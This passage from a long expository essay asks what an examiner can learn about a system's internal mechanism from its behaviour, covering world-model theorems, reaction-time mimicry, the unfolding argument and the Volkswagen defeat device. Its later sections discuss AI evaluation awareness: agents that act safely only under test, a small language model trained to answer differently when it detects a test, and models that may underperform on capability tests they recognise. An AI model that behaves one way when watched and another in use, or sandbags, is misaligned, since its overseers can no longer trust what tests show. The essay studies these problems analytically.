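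The conjecture cannot be a strict logical truth, because a table could arise by chance, so Garrabrant hoped for a probabilistic version. It also risks becoming trivial. Some wasps, for example, follow a fixed routine even when it has stopped being useful. If evolution counts as a search and the wasp's ancestral surroundings count as its model of the world, almost any useful behaviour has an agent among its causes. Garrabrant was inclined to include evolution, but this makes the conclusion much less informative.

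The main difficulty for someone examining a box is that the conjecture does not specify where the agent is. An agent that wrote a table years ago cannot respond to a situation the table leaves out, but an agent inside the box might. *Behavior versus structure*, a short introduction to the topic, argues that the question matters for AI safety because agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not extend to others, whereas agent-like structure implies that it will.

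*Agent structure problem*, an index of posts, lists work on this question up to March 2026. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* reports that the project was too short to find and prove a theorem, and that it worked instead on what "structure" and "planning" could mean mathematically. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a limited result. It represents ways of acting as finite-state machines, calculates how robust an "unstructured" one can be, and shows that all machines above that level share a certain feature. This is the kind of theorem Garrabrant wanted, but it is about the pattern of a machine's states, which a circuit and a program could both implement.

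### What timing adds

An outside examiner can also measure how long each answer takes. Insertion sort needs 999 comparisons for a list of 1,000 numbers that is already in order and 499,500 for one in reverse order. Selection sort, which repeatedly looks for the smallest remaining number, needs 499,500 in both cases. The two programs compute the same function but have different timing.

If we know how fast a system's hardware can run, we can rule out mechanisms that would be too slow to produce its behaviour. Suppose that the hardware can make at most a billion comparisons per second. Insertion sort would take over eight minutes to put a million reversed numbers in order, so a box that finishes in one second must be using something else. A box that takes eight minutes could be using almost any sorting method, because its builder could have added delays to a fast program. Feldman and Ballard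 applied this reasoning to the brain in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise things in a few hundred, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row and must do much of the work in parallel.

Requiring human-like timing makes Block's table larger but does not exclude it. McDermott notes that a person would probably need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. To be convincing, the machine would have to store a time for each character it types.

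Errors can also be informative. A child who writes 52 − 37 = 25 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Brown and Burton, in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), used such patterns to identify the faulty procedure a pupil was following. But because wrong answers are also outputs, two mechanisms that agree on every output make the same errors, and only their timing could distinguish them.

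### Reaction times and mimicry

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much reaction times reveal. In an experiment by Shepard and Metzler (1971), people looked at drawings of two solid shapes and judged whether the shapes were the same. The time they took increased steadily with the angle between the shapes. This could happen if they rotated a picture in their minds, but also if they stored a description of the shape as a list of statements and updated its angle in small steps.

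Anderson (1978), in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour can't settle this. A theory of this kind combines a representation with a process that acts on it, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Let f translate every picture into a different description, and let T rotate a picture slightly. Someone with descriptions could then use the process

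f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

which, read from right to left, turns the description into a picture, rotates it, and turns it back into a description. The final answers are the same. The trick is the one that made the water tanks and the electronic circuit equivalent. If we also assume that each translated step takes as long as the original one, the reaction times match as well. Anderson thought that physiological evidence might still decide the matter.

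Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn each replied to Anderson in 1979. Roughly, they objected that the mimicking process has extra work to do, and that theorists should not be free to choose whatever speeds make a theory fit. Anderson seems right that the data cannot rule out either theory if the speeds can be chosen freely. The replies are persuasive to the extent that psychologists have independent reasons to think some operations take longer than others.

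A similar problem arises over whether the mind does things one at a time or all at once. Sternberg (1966) had people memorise a few digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each additional digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds, which suggests that they checked the digits one by one. Townsend (1972), in *Some Results Concerning the Identifiability of Parallel and Serial Processes*, showed that a parallel process can produce the same times.

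Suppose there are two digits to check, and the chance that a check finishes in the next millisecond does not depend on how long it has been running. The serial system checks one digit at a time, taking 40 milliseconds on average for each. The parallel system starts both checks together with half the capacity each, so each would take 80 milliseconds on average at that rate. The first to finish therefore takes 40 milliseconds on average. The other then gets the full capacity and takes another 40 milliseconds on average. The whole distribution of finishing times is the same in both systems, so repeating the experiment would not distinguish them.

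A different experiment can help, and Townsend himself argued in 1990 that researchers could and should distinguish the two kinds of process. Townsend and Nozawa (1995) developed a method that slows each part of the task separately. Suppose someone has to check two dots, and a check takes 100 milliseconds for a bright dot and 200 for a dim one. Ignoring random variation, the total times are:

| | Both bright | One dim | Both dim |
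|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Both at once | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Dimming the second dot adds 100 milliseconds in the serial system but nothing in the parallel one, which was already waiting for the first dim dot. Inferring the structure from this difference assumes *selective influence*, which means that dimming a dot slows only the check of that dot. A parallel system could match the serial times if dimming one dot also slowed the check of the other by the right amount.

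### The unfolding argument

Mimicry also causes a problem for some theories of consciousness, such as integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. On this theory, a *recurrent* network, which contains loops, can be conscious, but a *feedforward* network, in which signals travel only from input to output, cannot. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) claims that nobody could test such a theory scientifically.

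To see how unfolding works, take a recurrent network with a single unit, s, that reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It combines each new digit with its own previous value:

s(t) = s(t−1) ⊕ x(t)

For three digits, a feedforward network can do the same with one copy of the unit for each step:

s₁ = x₁
s₂ = s₁ ⊕ x₂
s₃ = s₂ ⊕ x₃

The answers after each digit are the same, but no unit in the second network affects itself. The same method works for larger networks. Unfolding k units for T steps takes about kT units, plus some way to store each input until the step that uses it. For a network of 86 billion units, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain, unfolding one second in millisecond steps would take nearly 10¹⁴ units. That many would not fit in a skull, but the number grows only in proportion to the running time, so physics does not rule out the unfolded network, whereas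 it does rule out Block's table.

The argument has three main premises:

1. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what subjects report or do.
2. For any recurrent network and any finite time, some feedforward network gives the same outputs.
3. Systems with the same outputs give the same reports.

If a theory implies that only the recurrent network is conscious, no report could support that claim over its opposite. If both networks are conscious, consciousness does not depend on the loops. Doerig and colleagues add that brain scans can't settle which is right, because researchers use reports to identify which brain activity goes with consciousness.

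Usher (2021), in *Refuting the Unfolding-Argument on the Irrelevance of Causal Structure to Consciousness*, rejects the claim that the two networks are equivalent, arguing that the equivalence covers only fixed relations between inputs and outputs and does not cover the timing of responses or the effects of damage. A builder might be able to match the timing by adding delays. Damage distinguishes the networks better, but damaging selected parts requires intervening inside the system.

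Other critics reject the premise that the evidence consists of reports and behaviour. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) argue that a science of consciousness can also start from people's own experience. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig replied in 2022 that this doesn't rescue the theories. Their reply is understandable, because an unfolded copy of a person would describe its experience in the same words. Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness*, reject the same premise without relying on introspection alone. They point out that a large enough input–output table could pass any behavioural test, and they want researchers to develop theories of the processes behind consciousness and test them against internal evidence, such as brain scans or the structure of an AI model.

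Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept that the networks are equivalent from outside. Their earlier theory in effect described a system by its minimal machine, so it could not distinguish a recurrent network from its unfolded version or from a lookup table. They now judge whether systems are functionally the same by how internal interventions affect their internal states, as well as by their outputs. Cutting the feedback wire in the recurrent network above makes every answer depend only on the latest digit. No single cut in the unfolded network does this. If we cut the wire into s₃, for instance, the answer after two digits is still correct. In a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), Ma and Kanai require any computational property relevant to consciousness to show up in how a system responds to interventions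 and to be independent of how an observer labels its states. They present these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, even together.

By contrast, Pelczar denies in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that internal wiring matters. He retells Block's story with a computer that controls a human body by looking up each response in a huge set of spreadsheets. He holds that a system with the same input–output properties as a human brain has the same mental properties. This implies that the unfolded network is conscious if the original is, so Pelczar can accept all three premises and conclude that theories requiring loops are false.

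Looking inside the system could show whether it contains loops, but not whether loops are necessary for consciousness. Kanai and Ma's main result is therefore conditional: if consciousness depends on this kind of internal organisation, any system with the same organisation is also conscious. Studies of human brains can find out which activity accompanies people's reports, but there are no people whose brains produce the same behaviour without loops to compare them with.

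## Does competent behaviour show that a system contains a model of its world?

Garrabrant's rough description of an agent included a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next, including what will happen if the agent acts or if something outside it changes. According to several recent theorems, any agent that does well at enough different tasks must have the information in such a model, and an examiner can recover that information from the agent's choices.

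### Coping with changes to the environment

Suppose an agent earns a point each time it correctly guesses whether lamp Y is on. It can't see lamps X and Y, and its guesses don't affect them, but an examiner tells it beforehand how he will interfere with the panel. If X drives Y with a 10% fault rate and the examiner says he will force X on, the best guess is "on", which is right 90% of the time.

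If the agent always makes the best guess, an examiner who does not know the wiring can work it out from the guesses:

1. Announce that a random draw will force Y off with probability q, and will otherwise force X on.
2. Ask for the agent's guess at different values of q.
3. Find the value of q at which the guess changes from "on" to "off".

The guess changes at the value of q where Y is on exactly half the time, so (1 − q) · P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5. If that happens at q = 4/9, then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9. X must affect Y, because otherwise the guess would change as soon as q rose above 0.

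Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the examiner knows how the agent is scored. They also assume that the agent knows which change has occurred and makes the best decision under every mixture of *local* changes. A local change sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms its value without regard to the other variables. Under these assumptions, the examiner can use the agent's decisions to recover the whole causal graph, with its probabilities, for all the variables that affect the score. The result fails only in a set of cases with measure zero, such as when a variable changes how much the score varies but not its average, and so never affects the best decision.

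Real agents make mistakes. An agent's *regret* is how far its average score falls short of the best possible. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might change its guess at any q for which Y is on between 45% and 55% of the time, so the examiner's estimate could be anything from 0.82 to 1. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the examiner may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out low-regret decisions.

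This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the examiner sees how the agent responds to interventions. The result is still surprising because the examiner records only the agent's decisions, yet learns how variables he never measured affect one another. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment with several side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

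### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

An agent might instead stay in one environment and pursue many goals there. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to extract a model from such an agent. The smallest example has two states. Suppose a machine is either ready or jammed and has two buttons, "run" and "reset". Pressing "run" when the machine is ready jams it with probability p = 0.25, a value the examiner doesn't know. Pressing "reset" when it is jammed usually makes it ready again.

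The examiner gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press "run" first and then have the machine jam at most k times in ten runs, or it can press "reset" first and then have the machine jam more than k times in ten runs. The first press only signals which way the agent has chosen and does not count as a run. After that the agent has no influence over the number of jams, so its best first press depends on which outcome is more probable. The procedure is:

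1. Set k to 0 and ask which button the agent would press first.
2. If the answer is "reset", raise k by one and ask again.
3. Stop at the first k for which the agent would press "run", and call it k*.
4. Estimate p as k*/10.

| k | Probability of at most k jams | Probability of more than k jams | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | reset |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | reset |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | run |
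| 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | run |

The answer changes at k = 2, which gives an estimate of 0.2. With goals of 100 runs, it would change at k = 25, for an estimate of 0.25. The examiner never has to see the machine jam. In a larger environment, repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives estimates of all the transition probabilities.

Suppose that the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The estimate from N runs then satisfies

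|k*/N − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent (δ = 0), this bound is 0.14 with ten runs and 0.04 with 100. For an agent that does only half as well as possible (δ = 0.5), the bound with 100 runs is 0.06. Richens and colleagues state the bound in terms of a goal's depth, which is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. A goal with N runs has depth 2N + 1.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state and chooses without randomness. Even under these conditions, the agent need not model rare events. If p is below about 0.067, ten runs without a jam are more probable than not, so a perfect agent presses "run" at k = 0 and the estimate is zero. An agent whose goals all have to be met on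 the next step need not model any transition probability. For example, if both buttons were equally likely to jam the machine, either press would be optimal whatever that probability was.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents for each of several amounts of experience. With goals built from up to 100 attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.032 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents, yet the procedure still worked. But these agents chose their actions using an explicit model they had learned. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it provides little evidence about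 agents built without one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later relaxed the assumptions to allow agents that choose at random and cannot fully see the state, provided that δ is less than 0.5. At δ = 0.5 the theorem fails, because an agent that tossed a coin for each first press would still do at least half as well as possible, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

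*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent's regret is low on average over the examiner's goals, so the agent may fail at some of them. Regret is the agent's shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. With an average regret of 5%, the bound on the average error never falls below 0.05, however many runs the goals involve. Nayebi also shows that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities is not enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a machine that jammed when the agent pressed one button would have jammed if the agent had pressed the other.

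All these theorems start from a premise about the agent's performance, which someone has to establish. To measure an agent's regret, an examiner needs to know how well the best possible agent would have done, which usually requires already knowing the environment. Testing is also finite, so an agent that has done well on every goal tried so far may fail on the next. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

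### Is there a model inside the agent?

Two agents could press the same buttons for different reasons. Suppose one stores the number 0.25 and calculates the two probabilities each time it gets a goal. The other stores a list, written by someone who knew the machine, of which button to press first for each value of k. The extraction procedure gives the same estimate for both. Changing the first agent's stored number to 0.6 would move its switching point from 2 to 6 and also change its choices for goals with more runs. Changing any single entry in the second agent's list would not have that effect.

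Recovering p from an agent's choices therefore shows that its policy, the rule that links situations and goals to actions, carries information about p. The agent may still have no internal variable that represents p and drives its choices. Similarly, someone could work out facts about the moon's orbit from a tide table even though no part of the table represents the moon.

Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem proves the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that it does not support deeper claims about what the agent knows. Their main claim is that learning the policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning the model. Their paper's title is accurate in that sense, but many readers will take "contain" to mean that part of the agent does the predicting.

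The goals in the proof don't require much planning either. Cifuentes shows that an optimal agent can make the right first choice and then act at random, because random moves will eventually bring it back to the right state as often as it needs. The agent can even succeed without seeing anything, since the goals concern the real state of the environment and not the agent's observations of it. Cifuentes adds that the result might no longer hold if the agent also had to be quick.

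As with Block's table, a size limit can rule out a list of answers for every possible goal, because the number of goals grows very fast with their depth. But the proof uses only N goals for each transition, and a list of answers for those goals would be short.

Nayebi's results for agents that cannot see the full state come closer to a claim about internal structure. If two histories end in the same observation but call for different bets, an agent that bets well after both must have a memory that differs between them. Déletang and colleagues made the same inference about memory, but Nayebi also limits how often a good agent can confuse the two histories. Under the added assumption that agents make no unnecessary distinctions, Nayebi proves that any two agents whose regret approaches zero must sort histories into the same groups. They may still encode the groups differently, just as two minimal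 machines may differ in the names of their states.

Researchers with access to a network's internals usually look for a world model by changing the part that seems to represent some fact, then checking whether the network behaves as if the fact had changed. Richens and colleagues think that this risks circular reasoning, because expecting competent behaviour after such a change amounts to assuming that the agent has a causal model. The reasoning does seem circular if one assumes the outcome in advance, but an experimenter can make the change in a real network and find that the behaviour doesn't change to match, so the test can fail. A later section discusses such experiments.

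### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Even if an agent acts on a world model, its behaviour in one environment may not reveal what it would do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much it reveals under assumptions that favour the examiner. They assume that the agent has a causal model and always chooses the best option according to that model. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the examiner observed it. The examiner knows what the agent is maximising and has unlimited data from that environment.

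Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of the five have good blood pressure. The question is what the AI will do with patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the data but favour different treatments:

| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
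|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, rival model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models differ over the three types of patient whose blood pressure was not good initially. In the first model, once these patients take the second drug, treatment 1 works for two of the three types and treatment 0 works for none. In the rival model, treatment 0 works for all three and treatment 1 works for none. The data include none of these patients with good blood pressure, so an AI that predicted everything correctly in the original environment could have learned either model.

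The data still confine each treatment's success rate to a range, by the same calculation as for the lamps. Of all patients, 20% have good blood pressure and do well on treatment 0. Anywhere from none to all of the 60% without good blood pressure could also do well on it, so its success rate lies between 20% and 80%. For treatment 1, the rate lies between 40% and 100%. The examiner can rule out a treatment only if its whole range lies below the range of another. Bellot and colleagues prove that otherwise, when there are two options, the treatment is the best choice in some model compatible with the data, so no other analysis of the same data could rule it out.

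The examiner could do better if most patients already resembled those in the new setting. For example, if 90% had good blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 40%, the ranges would be 0.72 to 0.82 for treatment 1 and 0.36 to 0.46 for treatment 0. These ranges don't overlap, so the AI would be certain to choose treatment 1.

Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the ranges, if its model is correct in each. But if the agent learns that blood pressure now works differently but not how, the examiner cannot rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues conclude that observers can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful, because that too depends on which model it has.

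### Goals and planners

The examiner in these results knows the agent's goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer an unknown goal from behaviour. It usually assumes that the agent chooses well, and without that assumption almost any goal fits the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat an agent as a goal R combined with a planner p, which turns a goal into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The examiner sees at most π. Consider a chess program that loses every game as fast as possible. At least three combinations fit its moves:

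- a good planner whose goal is to lose
- a planner that always picks the worst move for its goal, which is to win
- a planner that plays these moves whatever its goal is, with no goal at all

These moves could also come from a good planner whose goal is to make exactly them. Any policy could be produced by the same combinations of planner and goal, so watching more games would not help to identify the right one.

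A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much either. Any program that computes π can be turned into one of these artificial combinations by adding a few lines. The true goal and planner also compute π when run together, so the shortest program for π cannot be much longer than the shortest description of that pair. The simplest artificial combination is therefore never much more complicated than the true pair, and it may be simpler.

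The replies add the assumption that the agent makes the best possible choices for its goal. Changing its environment can then reveal that goal. A mouse that always turns left may want the cheese on the left or may just prefer turning left, and moving the cheese shows which. Richens and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh that observers need to see even a perfect agent's choices in several environments to determine its goal fully.

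Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, try to learn the planner as well. One of their methods learns it from an agent's behaviour on tasks whose goals are known, then uses it to infer unknown goals on other tasks. This seems reasonable for people, who probably reason similarly across tasks, but behaviour on the known tasks cannot confirm that the agent uses the same planner on the others.

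Knowing what the agent can do also helps. If a chess program plays well when asked to win, its losses when asked to lose are probably not accidents. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's abilities in controlled tasks and then assess how fully it uses them to pursue a given goal. Their method assumes that the agent does its best in those tasks, but it may not if it recognises that it is being tested.

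Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact about a system's goals. They criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts an agent as directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its choices. If a mouse heads for some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. This is a fair criticism of a measure computed from one set of observations. But many of their questions, such as whether the mouse would run after a replacement piece of cheese, concern what it would do in untried situations, and experiments could answer them one at a time.

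The same ambiguity applies to an agent's beliefs. An agent that presses "reset" at k = 2 on the jamming machine may be overestimating the chance of a jam, or it may prefer that button for some other reason. The theorem of Richens and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent actually succeeds at the stated goals. They also describe a version that recovers the agent's own, possibly mistaken, model, but this version assumes that the agent pursues the goal it was given and acts consistently with its beliefs.

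### Testing sequence models

The theorems don't determine how much of a world model a particular trained system has. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in two studies of transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) proposes tests based on Myhill and Nerode's criterion for when two input histories lead to the same state. In a grid of two-way streets, for example, going one block north and then one block east leads to the same corner as going east and then north. A model with a correct map should therefore allow the same onward routes after either path. The *compression* test checks this for pairs of histories that lead to the same state.

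The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are possible from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after only one of the two histories. Precision is the share of the differences between the continuations the model allows after each history that are real. Checking only the next step would miss many errors, since two street corners may allow the same next turn but different routes after it.

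Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. Almost every next turn the models produced was legal, but those trained on efficient routes did badly on the new tests, and the street maps implied by their outputs included streets that don't exist. Forcing detours at about 1% of turns reduced one model's success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random walks had a much more accurate map. That fits Nayebi's account, because random walks require a model to distinguish corners that efficient routes seldom visit.

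These tests use only outputs, so a model that passed them all could still be a lookup table. Failure is more informative, because a system that chose its turns using a correct map would treat two routes to the same corner alike. But a network that fails might still contain a correct map that its later layers use poorly.

The other study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tests whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues trained it on ten million sequences, and it predicted new orbits accurately. They then trained it a little further on new tasks and examined how it generalised. If it relied on the planets' positions, velocities and masses, it should have generalised in terms of those quantities, but it showed little tendency to do so. When they trained it to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical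 law of gravitation.

A network can predict an orbit without calculating any force. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that fits ellipses could likewise predict well but fail this test. A failure to generalise might also partly reflect how the researchers trained the network on the new task, since further training changes its weights. The result is therefore good evidence that this transformer did not rely on Newton's laws, but weaker evidence that it had no world model at all.

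Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *From Kepler to Newton* by having their transformers predict positions as continuous numbers rather than tokens from a fixed set. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The networks then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When the researchers also restricted each network to the most recent positions, its internal activations represented Newtonian forces instead.

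## What if the system behaves differently when it is tested?

Vafa and colleagues could assume that their transformers would give the same directions whether or not anyone was testing them. An examiner can't safely assume this about a system that responds to signs of a test. Its outputs under test may differ from its outputs in use, so the examiner doesn't even know the input–output function, let alone the mechanism behind it.

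A system that behaves differently when it is tested still has a single input–output function, because the signs of a test are inputs too. Suppose a program answers questions correctly when the word "exam" is on the screen and wrongly when it isn't. An examiner who asks every possible question but always leaves the word on the screen has tested only half of the input combinations. An examiner who knew that the word mattered could easily test the other half, but with a real system, examiners often don't know which features of the test affect its behaviour.

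### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show in a laboratory test that the car meets emission limits. The car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, which lasts about 31 minutes in the main American test. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* (2017) that the schedule is public so that anyone can repeat the test fairly, but this means manufacturers also know exactly what the test will look like.

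In 2013 ICCT, the International Council on Clean Transportation, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It hired West Virginia University to drive three of them on five routes in California with portable instruments on board. Two of the cars also took the standard test in the state regulator's laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. The results come from ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*:

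| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third | Not tested | Within the limit, except on hilly rural roads (about 10 times the limit) |

The first two cars were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Their road results showed that the laboratory figures did not represent ordinary driving. Comparison with the third car suggests that the instruments and routes did not produce the high readings by themselves.

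However, measuring the gap did not establish its cause. The environmental research institute SEI notes that diesel vehicles in general emit more on the road than in the laboratory, and that the reasons may include how the engine is set up, broken equipment, poor maintenance and tampering by owners. Another possible cause is a *defeat device*, which weakens the emission controls in normal driving.

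On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars' software detected emission tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen publicly admitted this, but few technical details came out.

Contag and colleagues found the details in the software of the engine's control computer, which the supplier Bosch had made. They also had Bosch's function sheets, internal documents that describe each part of the software and are traded online by car enthusiasts. A variable whose name translates as "customer-specific acoustic condition" was 1 while the car might be in a test and 0 once the software had ruled that out. Later versions compared the distance the car had covered over time with the profiles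 of known tests. If the car had strayed from all of them, the variable changed to 0 and the engine could change settings such as how much exhaust it recirculated. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter.

Felix Domke, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier confirmed that a Volkswagen Sharan had the function by driving the car through the test schedule and recording its data. The team then wrote a program to look for the same code elsewhere and found 406 potential defeat devices in 926 versions of the software.

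| Evidence | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Both Volkswagens met the limit on the standard schedule | What they emitted in ordinary driving |
| Road test | They emitted many times the limit in ordinary driving | Why they did |
| Engine software | What ended the test mode, and which settings could then change | How much pollution each change caused |
| Function sheets | What the variables stood for, and that Bosch had documented the function | Who at Volkswagen decided to use it |

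The same team found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. The software cleaned out the car's nitrogen-oxide trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes, so the car resembled Moore's rival turnstile, which jams once the test is over. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a test, but a timer can have the same effect without detecting one.

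A system can also behave differently in tests without anyone having set out to cheat. In the early 1990s, to stop Cadillacs from stalling, General Motors changed the fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This produced extra carbon monoxide, which laboratories missed because they tested cars with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine.

### Evaluation awareness

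The corresponding idea in AI is *evaluation awareness*, the dependence of a system's behaviour on signs that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines it formally. Another version of the paper is titled *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*.

Let h be the conversation so far, and let z be any further information available to the system. A hypothesis θ about the system specifies the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each action a. The system is evaluation-aware if these probabilities depend on a signal Z that carries some information about whether a test is under way. The signal doesn't have to be reliable, and the system doesn't have to know what it means. The word "awareness" is therefore slightly misleading, since Fiat's timer would count. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes a system that fails when a familiar cue is missing from one that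 uses the cue to pursue different aims, but the two can behave the same way throughout a test.

The *indistinguishability set* of a test is the equivalence class of hypotheses that the test cannot tell apart from the true one. Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The examiner observes behaviour in only a finite set of histories.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on the signal.
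3. Two different hypotheses agree on all the tested histories, for every value the signal can take during the test, but disagree elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test of that kind can distinguish the two hypotheses. This follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so the theorem isn't surprising. How much it matters in practice depends on whether real systems leave such pairs of hypotheses open. If they do, repeating the test doesn't help, because every repetition includes the same signs of testing.

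Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

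As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one of two harmless labels depending on whether its instructions described a test or normal use. With the wording from its training, the model gave the intended label for every new question. When the instructions had the same meaning but different wording, it did so only 16% of the time, and usually gave neither label. Santos-Grueiro takes the ease of the training as evidence against the hope that learning favours simpler systems that behave the same whether or not they are being tested. This seems too strong, because the training rewarded exactly the behaviour in question. The demonstration shows that a language model can behave differently when tested, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce that behaviour.

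There is separate evidence that language models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the one from a test about 83% of the time. People scored 92%, and guessing would give 50%. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may still behave the same way in tests as in real use.

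A test can be hard to interpret if the system detects that it is being tested, even when nobody knows whether this changed its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes preliminary tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found no new cases of egregious misalignment, but the model often produced statements that it was probably being tested. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about whether the model was aligned or misaligned without substantial further experiments.

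A system may also respond to a hidden trigger that no test includes, so it can pass the tests without recognising them as tests.

### What an evaluator can certify

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) asks what an evaluator can learn from a system passing or failing a test about the distinctions the system can draw.

Mahran represents each party by a *partition*, which sorts the possible inputs into groups whose members the party cannot tell apart. The central assumption is that a system gives the same reply to any two inputs in the same group. In the *echo test*, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot tell apart from that input.

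Suppose there are four inputs, which are cards showing a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The evaluator sees only colour, so its partition has two groups, the red cards and the blue cards. Three systems take the test, and each replies by showing a card:

| Card sent | System that sees colour and shape | System that sees only colour | System that sees only shape |
|---|---|---|---|
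| Red circle | Red circle | Red circle | Red circle |
| Red square | Red circle | Red circle | Red square |
| Blue circle | Blue circle | Blue circle | Red circle (fails) |
| Blue square | Blue circle | Blue circle | Red square (fails) |

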